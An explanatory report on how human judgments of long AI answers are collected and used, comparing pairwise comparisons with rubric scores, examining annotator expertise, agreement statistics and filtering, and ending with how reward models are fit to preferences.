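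Annotators do not need to judge all 4,950 possible pairs in a set of 100 answers. After reanalyzing 101 datasets from several fields, Kinnear and colleagues concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 100 answers, that means 500 comparisons if each one counts toward both answers, or 1,000 if it counts toward only one. Some projects try to use fewer by choosing each new pair based on earlier results, but this can inflate a common estimate of how reliable the scores are.

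If an annotator gives Answer B a 6 and Answer A a 4, the scores show which answer the annotator preferred and by how much. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that this extra information doesn't necessarily make scoring better, because experiments show that people make different kinds of errors when they score than when they compare. According to *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), comparisons give better estimates only when they are sufficiently less noisy than scores. The paper recommends collecting a few judgments in each format, estimating the noise, and then choosing.

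Comparing may help most when the quality being judged is vague. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts scored and compared paintings. On all five dimensions, they agreed with each other more when comparing, with the largest gain for overall quality and the smallest for the use of color. Overall usefulness is similarly vague. But comparing two 600-word answers means remembering one while reading the other, whereas a person can take in two paintings at a glance.

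Annotators can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested comparisons on problems with known solutions. Teams had written 279 arguments, averaging 162 words, for their answers, and raters chose the better-justified argument in each pair. Online workers chose the argument for the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time, and six experts with training in logic or reasoning did so 74.4% of the time. The experts judged only nine of the 17 problems, and on those nine, a simple average across problems gives 71% for the workers and 81% for the experts.

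The workers did well on most problems, but on one test of critical reasoning they chose the argument for the more accurate answer only 36% of the time. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would have made the wrong result look more certain.

### What happens when annotators can call a tie

Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, had physicians compare pairs of AI-written answers to questions from the public. There were four batches of 100 questions, and two physicians judged each batch. For every pair, they answered six questions:

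- **Correctness:** which answer is more accurate, given the current scientific and clinical consensus?
- **Helpfulness:** which is more helpful, "considering the question's intent"?
- **Harmfulness:** which poses a higher risk of causing harm?
- **Reasoning:** which demonstrates better reasoning steps?
- **Efficiency:** which gives accurate medical knowledge without omitting important facts or adding extraneous ones?
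- **Bias:** which contains information biased toward any demographic group?

The options were Response A, Response B, "tie" (equally good) and "neither" (equally bad). The table shows how often the two physicians chose the same option, with the rate expected by chance in brackets.

| Criterion | First batch | Fourth batch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 45% (25%) | 49% (42%) |
| Helpfulness | 47% (27%) | 20% (19%) |
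| Harmfulness | 51% (38%) | 81% (82%) |
| Reasoning | 40% (27%) | 27% (27%) |
| Efficiency | 32% (24%) | 11% (11%) |
| Bias | 92% (90%) | 95% (95%) |

Kappa for helpfulness falls from 0.27 in the first batch to 0.01 in the fourth. Length cannot explain the drop, because the researchers limited the models to three sentences per answer.

Annotators agreed least on efficiency in the first and fourth batches, perhaps partly because of how the question was worded. On physicians' advice, the researchers had merged separate questions about missing and unnecessary content. An annotator comparing a complete but padded answer with a concise but incomplete one has to decide which fault is worse, without guidance from the question.

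The physicians rarely favored opposite answers. Across the four batches they disagreed 1,239 times, and one chose Response A while the other chose Response B in only 11% of those cases. In 66%, one picked a winner and the other called a tie. The figures for chance agreement also suggest that the physicians used the options differently. Two people who use four options in the same proportions will match by chance at least 25% of the time. A chance agreement rate of 11% is possible only if the physicians favored different options, for example if one called ties much more often. A tie option reintroduces a private standard, which comparing is supposed to remove, because each annotator has to decide how large a difference is worth reporting.

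Yang and colleagues did not allow ties. They told their lawyers to choose a slight preference even if it felt like a coin toss. This produces a vote from every comparison, but some of those votes are guesses. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a compromise for long research reports. Annotators must choose a report, but they can mark their confidence as low, medium or high, and low-confidence pairs are judged again. They must also follow a reading order, because people tend to settle on a preference after skimming the first few paragraphs. They list what the query requires, read each report in full without comparing, reread the two side by side, and then choose.

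### Rubrics against comparisons in legal work

In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues tested rubrics against comparisons. They took 30 tasks and their rubrics from the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks included summarizing a credit agreement and drafting questions for a first client interview. For each task, the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the excellent, good and intermediate documents, using prompts that set the level of six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

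Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. On any one task, a lawyer saw one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often a single judgment favored the intended better document | 66.9% | 54.2% |

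A rank correlation of 1 means the lawyers' combined judgments put the three levels in the intended order, and random orders would average 0. Comparisons did better on both measures and took less than half the time per judgment.

The gap looks much larger in the first row because rank correlation combines many lawyers' judgments before checking the order. Each pair of levels on a task received about 17 comparisons. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of picking the better document, a majority of 17 will pick it about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will pick it only about 64% of the time. Combining the judgments widens a gap of 13 percentage points to almost 30. A project that collects one judgment per pair should expect the smaller gap.

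#### Was the intended order the right one?

The researchers constructed the quality order because they had no neutral way to measure quality. Defining it by rubric scores or by comparisons would have decided in advance which method did better. But this meant the lawyers were tested on whether they could infer the model's prompts. When the researchers checked the documents with GPT-5.4, it chose the excellent document over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one over the intermediate one in 67.

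The biggest concern is that comparisons may succeed partly because it is easy to see which of two documents is longer. The better document was almost always the longer one, and when the weaker document was longer, the lawyers chose the excellent one slightly less than half the time.

The most experienced lawyers also agreed least with the intended order. In comparisons, lawyers with at least 20 years of practice chose the intended better document 55.7% of the time, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. With rubrics, the senior lawyers' agreement was 50.6%, about chance. They may have been less careful, or their idea of good legal work may have differed from the one in the prompts. If the second explanation is right, a format can score well on this test by failing to capture what senior lawyers care about.

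#### Were the rubrics suited to the job?

When the researchers compared two documents on a single rubric item, both had earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. In the rest, the better document scored higher only slightly more often than the worse one. Excellent documents scored higher than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%.

This problem arises when a list of required elements is used to rank documents that mostly contain the same ones. Three versions of Answer B, all with both monthly costs and correct arithmetic, would tie on the two-item car rubric even if one explained the choice much better. The legal rubrics were mostly relevant, since 80% of a sample of 84 items matched one of the six qualities in the prompts, but most of those items matched completeness. A rubric with more items on depth and judgment might have done better, so the result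 is evidence against using these rubrics for ranking, not against rubrics in general. A developer can also see from a low rubric score what an answer is missing, but not from a lost comparison.

The time saving depends on how many answers there are per question. With three documents, a lawyer makes three judgments in either format. With six documents, comparing every pair takes 15 judgments, or about 29 minutes at the lawyers' median speed, while scoring all six with a rubric takes about 28. With ten, comparing takes 86 minutes and scoring takes 47. A team choosing between two models avoids this problem because it needs only one comparison per question.

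### Ranking systems or checking one criterion

Developers also use human judgments to test automated evaluators. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark from their own organization, the Allen Institute for AI. The benchmark uses an LLM judge to score research reports on computer science. The judge gives one score for covering the necessary points, one for staying relevant and two for citations, and the overall score is the average of the four.

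Five experts read three reports at a time and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes and cost about $25 in expert time. Pairs of experts agreed on 55.0% of comparisons. The paper also reports 82.9% agreement when comparisons that only one expert calls a tie get half credit, but half credit could raise 55.0% to at most 77.5%, so the 82.9% must come from a different calculation.

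Agreement depended on which systems the experts were comparing. It was 55.3% when they compared the two strongest systems and 73.1% when they compared the strongest with the weakest. Low agreement can therefore mean that the reports were similar in quality rather than that the experts were poor judges.

#### Reading the correlations

The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the LLM judge with the experts. Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.40 for the ranking of the six systems and 0.25 for individual reports.

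A judge can be poor on individual reports and still rank systems well, because errors on single questions tend to cancel out. Suppose experts and an LLM judge each prefer system X to system Y on 60% of questions, independently of each other. They will agree on only 52% of questions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Over 100 questions, though, both will very probably rank X above Y.

The system-level result is still uncertain. Tau rose to 0.70 when the researchers left out Elicit, a system whose reports the experts ranked lower than the LLM judge did, perhaps because the study had reformatted them. It reached 1.00 when they counted only the comparisons on which the experts agreed. But the researchers singled out Elicit by looking at the disagreements, and with five systems left, tau is based on only ten pairs.

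#### Why preferences cannot test a criterion

In two smaller experiments, experts both ranked the reports and rated them on each criterion, which took 90 minutes per set. "Near-experts" chose existing questions in or close to their field. "Deep experts" wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately. In each cell of the table, the first number is how often the LLM judge's score agreed with the experts' overall preference, and the second is how often it agreed with their rating of the same thing.

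| LLM judge's score | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of necessary points | 25.0% → 58.3% | 25.3% → 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% → 43.3% | 22.7% → 54.7% |
| Whether citations support their claims | 53.3% → 50.0% | 49.3% → 50.7% |
| Whether claims have full support | 43.3% → 63.3% | 49.3% → 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% → 66.7% | 57.3% → 58.7% |

The coverage score seems to agree moderately well with experts' ratings of coverage, but a team that tested it against overall preferences would conclude that it was useless. Overall preferences are the wrong test because an expert can prefer a report with worse coverage for its better citations.

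The same would happen with the car answers. Answers B and C are equally actionable, so an accurate checker of actionability should rate them equally. But annotators who notice the $75 error will prefer Answer B, so the checker would seem wrong when compared with their preference.

Individual experts also weighted the criteria differently. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another put much more weight on whether claims were fully supported. An overall preference does not show which of these standards the expert applied.

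#### Does deeper expertise help?

Hwang and colleagues found that the LLM judge's overall score matched near-experts' preferences more often than deep experts' (65.0% against 57.3%), although they had expected deeper expertise to reduce noise and raise agreement with the judge. They conclude that LLM judges can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but not how a specialist would. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The experiments had only 60 and 75 pairs, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and the questions and one of the systems differed between the two experiments.

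A follow-up on relevance gives stronger evidence that expertise affects judgments. Deep experts and near-experts reviewed 151 cases where they had disagreed with the LLM judge. Both groups kept their own judgments at similar rates, but near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. Hwang and colleagues recommend specialists for criteria that require deep knowledge and near-experts for predicting what general users will think.

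### Whole answers or single sentences

In CQA-Eval (called LongQAEval in an earlier version), Bologna and colleagues tested whether physicians agree more when they rate an answer as a whole or one sentence at a time. Six physicians rated 300 answers to 100 patients' questions. Other physicians wrote a third of the answers, and two AI models wrote the rest. Each rater judged half of their answers as a whole and the other half by sentence, rating up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer.

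Annotators rated whether the answer was correct, relevant to the question and clear about risks. The table shows kappa for each format. The researchers calculated kappa for the sentence ratings in two ways, once from the individual ratings and once after combining them into a verdict on the answer.

| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
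| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Marking sentences helped with correctness, since a physician can check a single claim against medical knowledge. It hurt with relevance, which often depends on the surrounding sentences. One physician described sentence-level rating as "kind of tricky" because the highlighted text still needed its context. Agreement about risks was low in both formats, probably because raters have to work out which warnings are missing from the answer. A checklist of the risks for each question might work better.

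The 0.90 needs some caution because Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes the same chance agreement however lopsided the ratings are. Nearly all the sentences were correct, so the physicians mostly agreed that true statements were true. The result is weaker evidence of whether they would agree on false ones.

#### A different verdict on the same answers

The format also changed which answers looked best. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged individual sentences. GPT-4's answers scored 0.92 and 0.98. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and the researchers suspect that raters of whole answers mistook brevity for a lack of correct information. Judging individual sentences may remove this bias, but it could also hide important omissions, because an incomplete answer can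 still contain only true sentences.

#### Saving time by sampling

Marking every sentence took almost twice as long as rating whole answers. Bologna and colleagues found that marking three sentences per answer took about as long as rating the whole answer, and that the resulting ratings correlated above 0.8 with those from six sentences. Some of that correlation is due to overlap, because the three sentences were among the six.

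Checking a sample of sentences works for estimating a model's average accuracy, but it is a poor way to find a dangerous error in a particular answer. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is wrong, a random sample of three will include it 37.5% of the time. Even checking every sentence can miss an error that arises from combining them, such as two doses that are safe separately but not together.

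Annotators also need to mark the same passages for their judgments to be comparable. Hwang and colleagues first let experts choose which claims to check in each report, and the experts often chose different claims from the LLM judge. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked claims that the judge had already assessed. Agreement was 69% on whether a claim had full support and 75% on whether a citation supported its claim.

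### Choosing a format

The right format depends on the decision that the judgments will inform.

| Purpose | Suitable format | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two models | Comparisons of whole answers on many questions | Check whether the winner is simply longer |
| Decide whether a model is good enough to release | Scores with a description for each level, or rubric items that every answer must pass | Have annotators practice on the same examples |
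| Find false statements | Sentence-by-sentence marking | Mark every sentence if one error could cause harm |
| Find missing warnings or steps | A rubric written for the question | Write it before anyone reads the answers |
| Judge relevance | Ratings of whole answers | Show annotators the full question |
| Test an automated check of one criterion | Human ratings of the same criterion on the same passages | Do not substitute overall preferences |

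Developers can also train models on scores, comparisons or rubric results, and a format that ranks models well may not be the best one for training.

Many projects have more than one purpose and can combine formats. Yang and colleagues suggest giving annotators a rubric to guide their comparisons, instead of adding up its points. For the car question, annotators could mark each figure as right or wrong, then check whether the answer compares the two costs over the life of each car, before choosing between answers. They would find the $75 error before deciding whether they liked Answer C's tidy steps. The developer would have a ranking and a record of the error that put Answer C last.

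## Who should judge, and how far do judges agree?

The people who judge usefulness know different things. Crowdworkers do short tasks on platforms such as Prolific, usually with little training. Trained contractors, such as the annotators for WebGPT and HelpSteer, get detailed guidelines and often have to pass a test. Domain experts know the subject. Users know what they wanted, but many asked because they did not know the subject.

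### Judging unfamiliar subjects

In 2021, Krishna and colleagues asked volunteers what made long answers hard to judge. The volunteers named unfamiliar topics and length. They could look things up on Wikipedia, but thought experts would be better judges of correctness. Both answers in a pair were often fluent and similar in style until one drifted off topic, so a reader who stopped early could miss the difference.

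Annotators had similar complaints five years later in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), where they compared answers to coding questions on seven dimensions from the viewpoint of an invented user. Several said they skimmed the longest responses and relied on rules of thumb. They also struggled to tell whether a response met the invented user's technical preferences, which they did not always share or understand.

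Crowdworkers often disagree with each other. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support people's agency, 468 Prolific workers rated 900 responses. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha. When the researchers reviewed cases where the workers and an LLM judge differed, they tended to side with the LLM judge and suspected that the workers lacked knowledge or time.

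Crowdworkers can also agree with one another while applying a different standard from experts. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that crowdworkers rating summaries agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.48 to 0.51 on every quality. Alphas among experts ranged from 0.40 for relevance to 0.80 for consistency. Alpha between the two groups never exceeded 0.25, so a project that compared its crowdworkers only with each other would not have noticed how far they were from the experts.

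### Experts in seven fields

Fangyuan Xu and colleagues hired 13 experts through the freelancing site Upwork for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and had worked in it. For each question, the expert chose the better of two answers, noted whether the choice was difficult and wrote a paragraph justifying it.

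The questions came from two Reddit forums, Explain Like I'm Five and AskHistorians. In 65 pairs, people wrote both answers, and one had more upvotes. In the other 75, a highly upvoted human answer was paired with one from text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model. Kappa is missing from the table for fields with only one expert.

| Field | Chose the GPT-3 answer over the human one | Chose the higher-voted human answer | Kappa | Experts |
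|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 90% | 60% | 0.40 | 2 |
| Law | 90% | 60% | – | 1 |
| Physics | 65% | 50% | 0.50 | 2 |
| Technology and computer science | 60% | 40% | – | 1 |
| Biology | 53.3% | 76.7% | 0.52 | 3 |
| Chemistry | 50% | 70% | – | 1 |
| History | 24.4% | 80% | 0.65 | 3 |
| Average of fields | 61.8% | 62.4% | | |

Xu and colleagues describe the 61.8% as a slight preference for the model. But that average gives every field equal weight, although historians made 45 of the 145 judgments. If each judgment counts equally, the figure falls to 54% (78 of 145), which is close to an even split. The figures for single fields are also rough. The 90% for law comes from one person, who chose the model's answer in nine out of ten pairs.

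History was the model's worst field. It had the longest and most complex questions, and the human answers averaged 356 words.

Pairs of experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for WebGPT's contractors, who could also call a tie. Xu and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreement arose because the experts valued qualities such as completeness and conciseness differently, not because one of them judged badly. The experts still tended to favor longer answers, choosing the longer of the two 68% of the time.

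#### The reasons experts gave

The researchers compared 50 of the experts' justifications with 50 from WebGPT's annotators. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and WebGPT's annotators 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for WebGPT's annotators. For example, one expert preferred an answer about baldness because it covered both hormones and the environment, but pointed out that both answers left out genetics, which a reader with no other knowledge of the subject is unlikely to notice.

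WebGPT's annotators were much more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to expertise, but the two groups also had different instructions. WebGPT's annotators had to judge whether claims had support, not whether they were true, which may be why they wrote less about factuality. The groups also judged different questions, and the experts' justifications were about three times as long, so they had room to mention more aspects of each answer. The instructions explain the focus on conciseness less well, since irrelevant material came last in WebGPT's priorities.

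Both studies date from the GPT-3 era. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so experts now have to find subtler errors, and more of their disagreements may be about what a good answer should do.

### Experts on newer models

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists first practiced and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session. They then rated eight factors from 1 to 5, with a written description for each score.

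The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between responses. It was 0.27 overall, below a common minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement. It ranged from 0.09 for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the model's limits, to 0.30 for active listening. It was 0.20 for correctness and 0.27 for actionability. These figures would also be lower if the models' responses were similar in quality, because there would be few real differences to detect.

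Raters disagreed more where mistakes could be most dangerous. Their ratings differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for those about ADHD.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A, who gave the highest ratings, first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether a response would lead the person to seek help, since someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat. Expert C, the strictest rater, stressed cultural context.

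On boundaries, Expert C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few did, and 92% of the responses got a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that better measurement cannot resolve such disagreements. If the guidelines had specified whether an explicit reminder was necessary, the experts would probably have given more similar scores. But they could still have disagreed about whether the rule was good for patients, and the similar scores would have hidden that disagreement.

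Averaging more experts has the same limitation. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.269, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.525, and it would take nine psychiatrists to pass 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent agreement. The formula treats disagreement as error that cancels out when ratings are averaged. But if Expert A gives a response 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives it 2, the average is 3, which neither expert thinks is right.

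Other recent studies also suggest that experts' agreement depends on what they judge. In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts marked whether responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each item of a rubric. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts score emotional-support responses on how much each response soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user's view. The measures in the table differ, so only large gaps mean much.

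| Study | What experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Which of two answers is better | Kappa 0.40 to 0.65, by field |
| *PRBench* | Whether a response meets each rubric item | Kappa 0.59 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Soothing | Kappa 0.80 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Reframing | Kappa 0.69 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Endorsing | Kappa 0.40 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight factors, each from 1 to 5 | Alpha −0.20 to 0.21, by factor |

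### The users who asked

Even an expert outside annotator has to guess what the user wanted. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) studied people who read transcripts of other people's conversations with a recommendation chatbot. Their ratings of many supposedly separate qualities reflected a single overall impression, a strong halo effect. A reader of a transcript has little basis for judging, for example, how much the user trusted the chatbot.

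In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers a researcher's interests from chosen papers, suggests ways to tailor a report and then writes it. They had 21 researchers judge the tool in 90-minute interviews, using their own questions. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but the interviews revealed nine kinds of flaw that the team's automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated the user's expertise and suggestions that drifted away from the question.

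LLM judges given invented users chose tailored suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time, but five real users in an early trial liked the two kinds about equally. When Balepur and colleagues asked LLM judges to predict the 21 researchers' satisfaction, the judges never did better than always guessing the most common rating.

These users were researchers, so they could check more of the content than most people could. The person with the broken car knows whether they have $9,000 and how badly they need to get to work, but may be no better than an annotator at noticing that the $75 in Answer C is wrong. The deep experts in Hwang and colleagues' study avoided this problem by judging answers to questions they had written in their own specialties, but few projects can recruit such people for every subject.

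### What filtering does to agreement

Published agreement figures often describe only the ratings that a project kept. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Coherence | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.342 | 0.169 | 0.293 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.536 | 0.387 | 0.416 |
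| Post-processing | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.548 | 0.428 | 0.427 |

**Initial collection** covers the first ratings, before the team refined the process.

**After improvements** combines several changes. The team clarified the guidelines for difficult cases. Three people rated each response, and if their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed most. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and the data vendor removed the work of annotators whom it did not trust or who often disagreed with others.

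In post-processing, the team also dropped any remaining sample in which the helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the total.

In all, the dataset leaves out about half of the annotations. Clearer guidelines probably produced some of the rise in kappa from 0.465 to 0.706, but keeping only the closest ratings raises kappa even if nobody judges any better. If five annotators each rated a response "good" or "bad" by tossing a coin, at least three would always match, so a project that kept the three closest ratings would report perfect agreement, a kappa of 1.

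The rule can also discard the scores of annotators who are right. Suppose three annotators score Answer C for helpfulness. Two miss the $75 error and give it a 4, and one notices and gives it a 1. The gap is 3 points, so two more annotators join. One misses the error and gives a 3, and the other notices it and gives a 1. The three closest scores are 4, 4 and 3, so the dataset records near-perfect agreement that Answer C is very helpful. Those three scores average 3.7, compared with 2.6 for all five.

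HelpSteer3-Preference has an even higher kappa, 0.890, for preferences between two answers, rated from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues again collected three to five annotations per sample, kept the closest three, and dropped the sample if those differed by more than 2 points. They also dropped any sample that an annotator had marked as having no valid response. They attribute the high agreement to this filtering and to strict recruitment and quality control.

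Recruitment was stricter for science and mathematics, which required a relevant degree, and for code, which required work experience in software engineering. But kappa was 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions. After this much filtering, kappa cannot show whether specialists agree more than generalists.

Filtering annotators is easier to trust when researchers also publish the unfiltered results. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team could exclude annotators only for reasons unrelated to the two measures under test, such as failing attention checks or agreeing poorly with others. The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

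### Error or a difference in needs?

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement that a project should fix from disagreement it should record. The first kind, noise, comes from mistakes such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines. The second, signal, arises when a task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored HelpSteer2's individual annotations, with help from the dataset's creators, and examined the disagreements it had left out. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of pairs, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. In 15% of all pairs, annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. Kappa was 0.389, but this probably measures agreement on preferences between two responses, so it is not directly comparable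 with the figures for single scores.

The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and assigned causes. They did the same for MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair. A disagreement could have several causes, and the table leaves out causes related to refusing a request.

| Cause | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| How much detail to give | 44% | 38% |
| Format | 32% | 20% |
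| Errors in a response | 24% | 14% |
| Unclear request | 22% | 20% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% | 14% |
| How technical to be | 10% | 10% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Annotators could reasonably prefer either the 356-word response, which listed factors to consider, or the 53-word response, which explained that it depends on the person.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The evidence supports this for these datasets, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and their own agreement on the causes was moderate (kappas of 0.58 and 0.59). Errors in a response also contributed to about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 disagreements, and in those cases one annotator may have noticed an error that another missed.

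Disagreement about taste is also less informative about usefulness than it seems. If one annotator wants a long explanation of Answer B's break-even point and another wants only the number, a developer learns that people differ, but neither annotator knows which version this user needs. Knowing that people differ becomes useful if the model can ask the user, or if the user's message contains a clue, such as a request to keep it short.

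Showing annotators each other's reasons is a practical way to separate errors from differences in needs. An annotator who overlooked the $75 error will probably lower Answer C's score after seeing the calculation. But one who wants a more reliable car because they could lose their job if it broke down has no reason to change their mind.

#### People with different values

On some questions, people also want different things from an answer because their values differ. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries to judge responses to invented prompts on contested subjects. Participants ranked four responses per prompt, then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own criteria.

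After cleaning, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained. The criteria for a prompt sometimes conflict, so no response can fully satisfy all of them. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

OpenAI released the data in two versions. CoVal-full keeps conflicting criteria and averages 15.4 criteria per prompt. CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

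In a follow-up with 982 people and new responses, both versions predicted an individual's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time and matched the order in the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. The short version did as well as the full one, so removing the conflicts had almost no effect on predicting the average. It may still have disadvantaged people with minority views, because a combined ranking largely hides them.

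CoVal's prompts were meant to provoke disagreement about values, so its results are weak evidence of how often such disagreement affects ordinary advice. Some of the variation was noise rather than disagreement, and the cleaning removed entries such as "+1" and criteria that contradicted themselves. In related work on its Model Spec, OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared. It used some disagreements to clarify wording or draft proposals, then adopted some of the changes, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

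### Pay, time and permission to skip

Working conditions can undo the benefit of choosing the right judges. In December 2024, Google changed the rules for contractors who rated Gemini's responses through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch. Raters had been allowed to skip prompts that required critical expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Under the new rules, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing or if it had harmful content that required special consent.

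One contractor objected that skipping a task had let someone better qualified take it. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work.

Google has a point about format, which a rater can judge without knowing medicine. But the rater's impression of the format may influence the other scores, which is known as a halo effect. If a project averages the scores and ignores the notes, a guess about a drug dose counts as much as a pharmacist's judgment.

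Time limits put similar pressure on raters. The Gemini rater in the Guardian's September 2025 report had 15 minutes per task. The experts in Xu and colleagues' study reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each pair of answers in their own fields, including time to write a justification.

Annotators' pay varies widely. Some contractors who reviewed responses from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. The graduates who worked on *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* earned $35 an hour. Qualifications do not guarantee better treatment. Half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers, including one with a doctorate, told The Christian Science Monitor they had not been treated as respected professionals.

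These accounts describe conditions and do not measure how much accuracy suffers. But paying per task gives annotators an incentive to work quickly. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 per question, so an expert who took 15 minutes earned $13 an hour, and one who spent longer checking facts and took 30 minutes earned $6.50 an hour.

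## How do comparisons and scores train a model?

Suppose an annotator reads Answers A and B to the car question and records that B is better. Developers collect thousands of such choices and use them to fit a reward model, which can then score answers that no annotator has seen.

### From a choice to a reward

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took a GPT-3 model that they had trained on example answers and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word. The new layer outputs one number, the reward for a given answer to a given question.

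Annotators never supply that number, so developers need a formula that connects rewards to choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that turns comparisons into rankings:

probability that B beats A = σ(reward of B − reward of A)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which converts any number into a probability. If the reward model scores Answer B at 1.2 and Answer A at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that B wins is 0.69.

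The loss measures how poorly the reward model predicted what the annotator chose:

loss = −ln(predicted probability of the annotator's choice)

The annotator chose B, so the loss is −ln(0.69) = 0.371. If the annotator had chosen A, it would have been −ln(0.31) = 1.171. Software then adjusts the reward model slightly to reduce the loss, which here means raising B's reward and lowering A's. The strength of this adjustment is 1 minus the predicted probability of the annotator's choice: 0.31 if they chose B, and 0.69 if they chose A. Surprising choices therefore change the reward model more, even when they are annotator mistakes.

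As with the scores behind rankings, only differences between rewards matter. One of NVIDIA's reward models gave answers to a standard test rewards ranging from −33.50 to 2.654. A developer can interpret a reward of −5 only by comparing it with the rewards of other answers to the same question.

Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. The annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator's choice would have.

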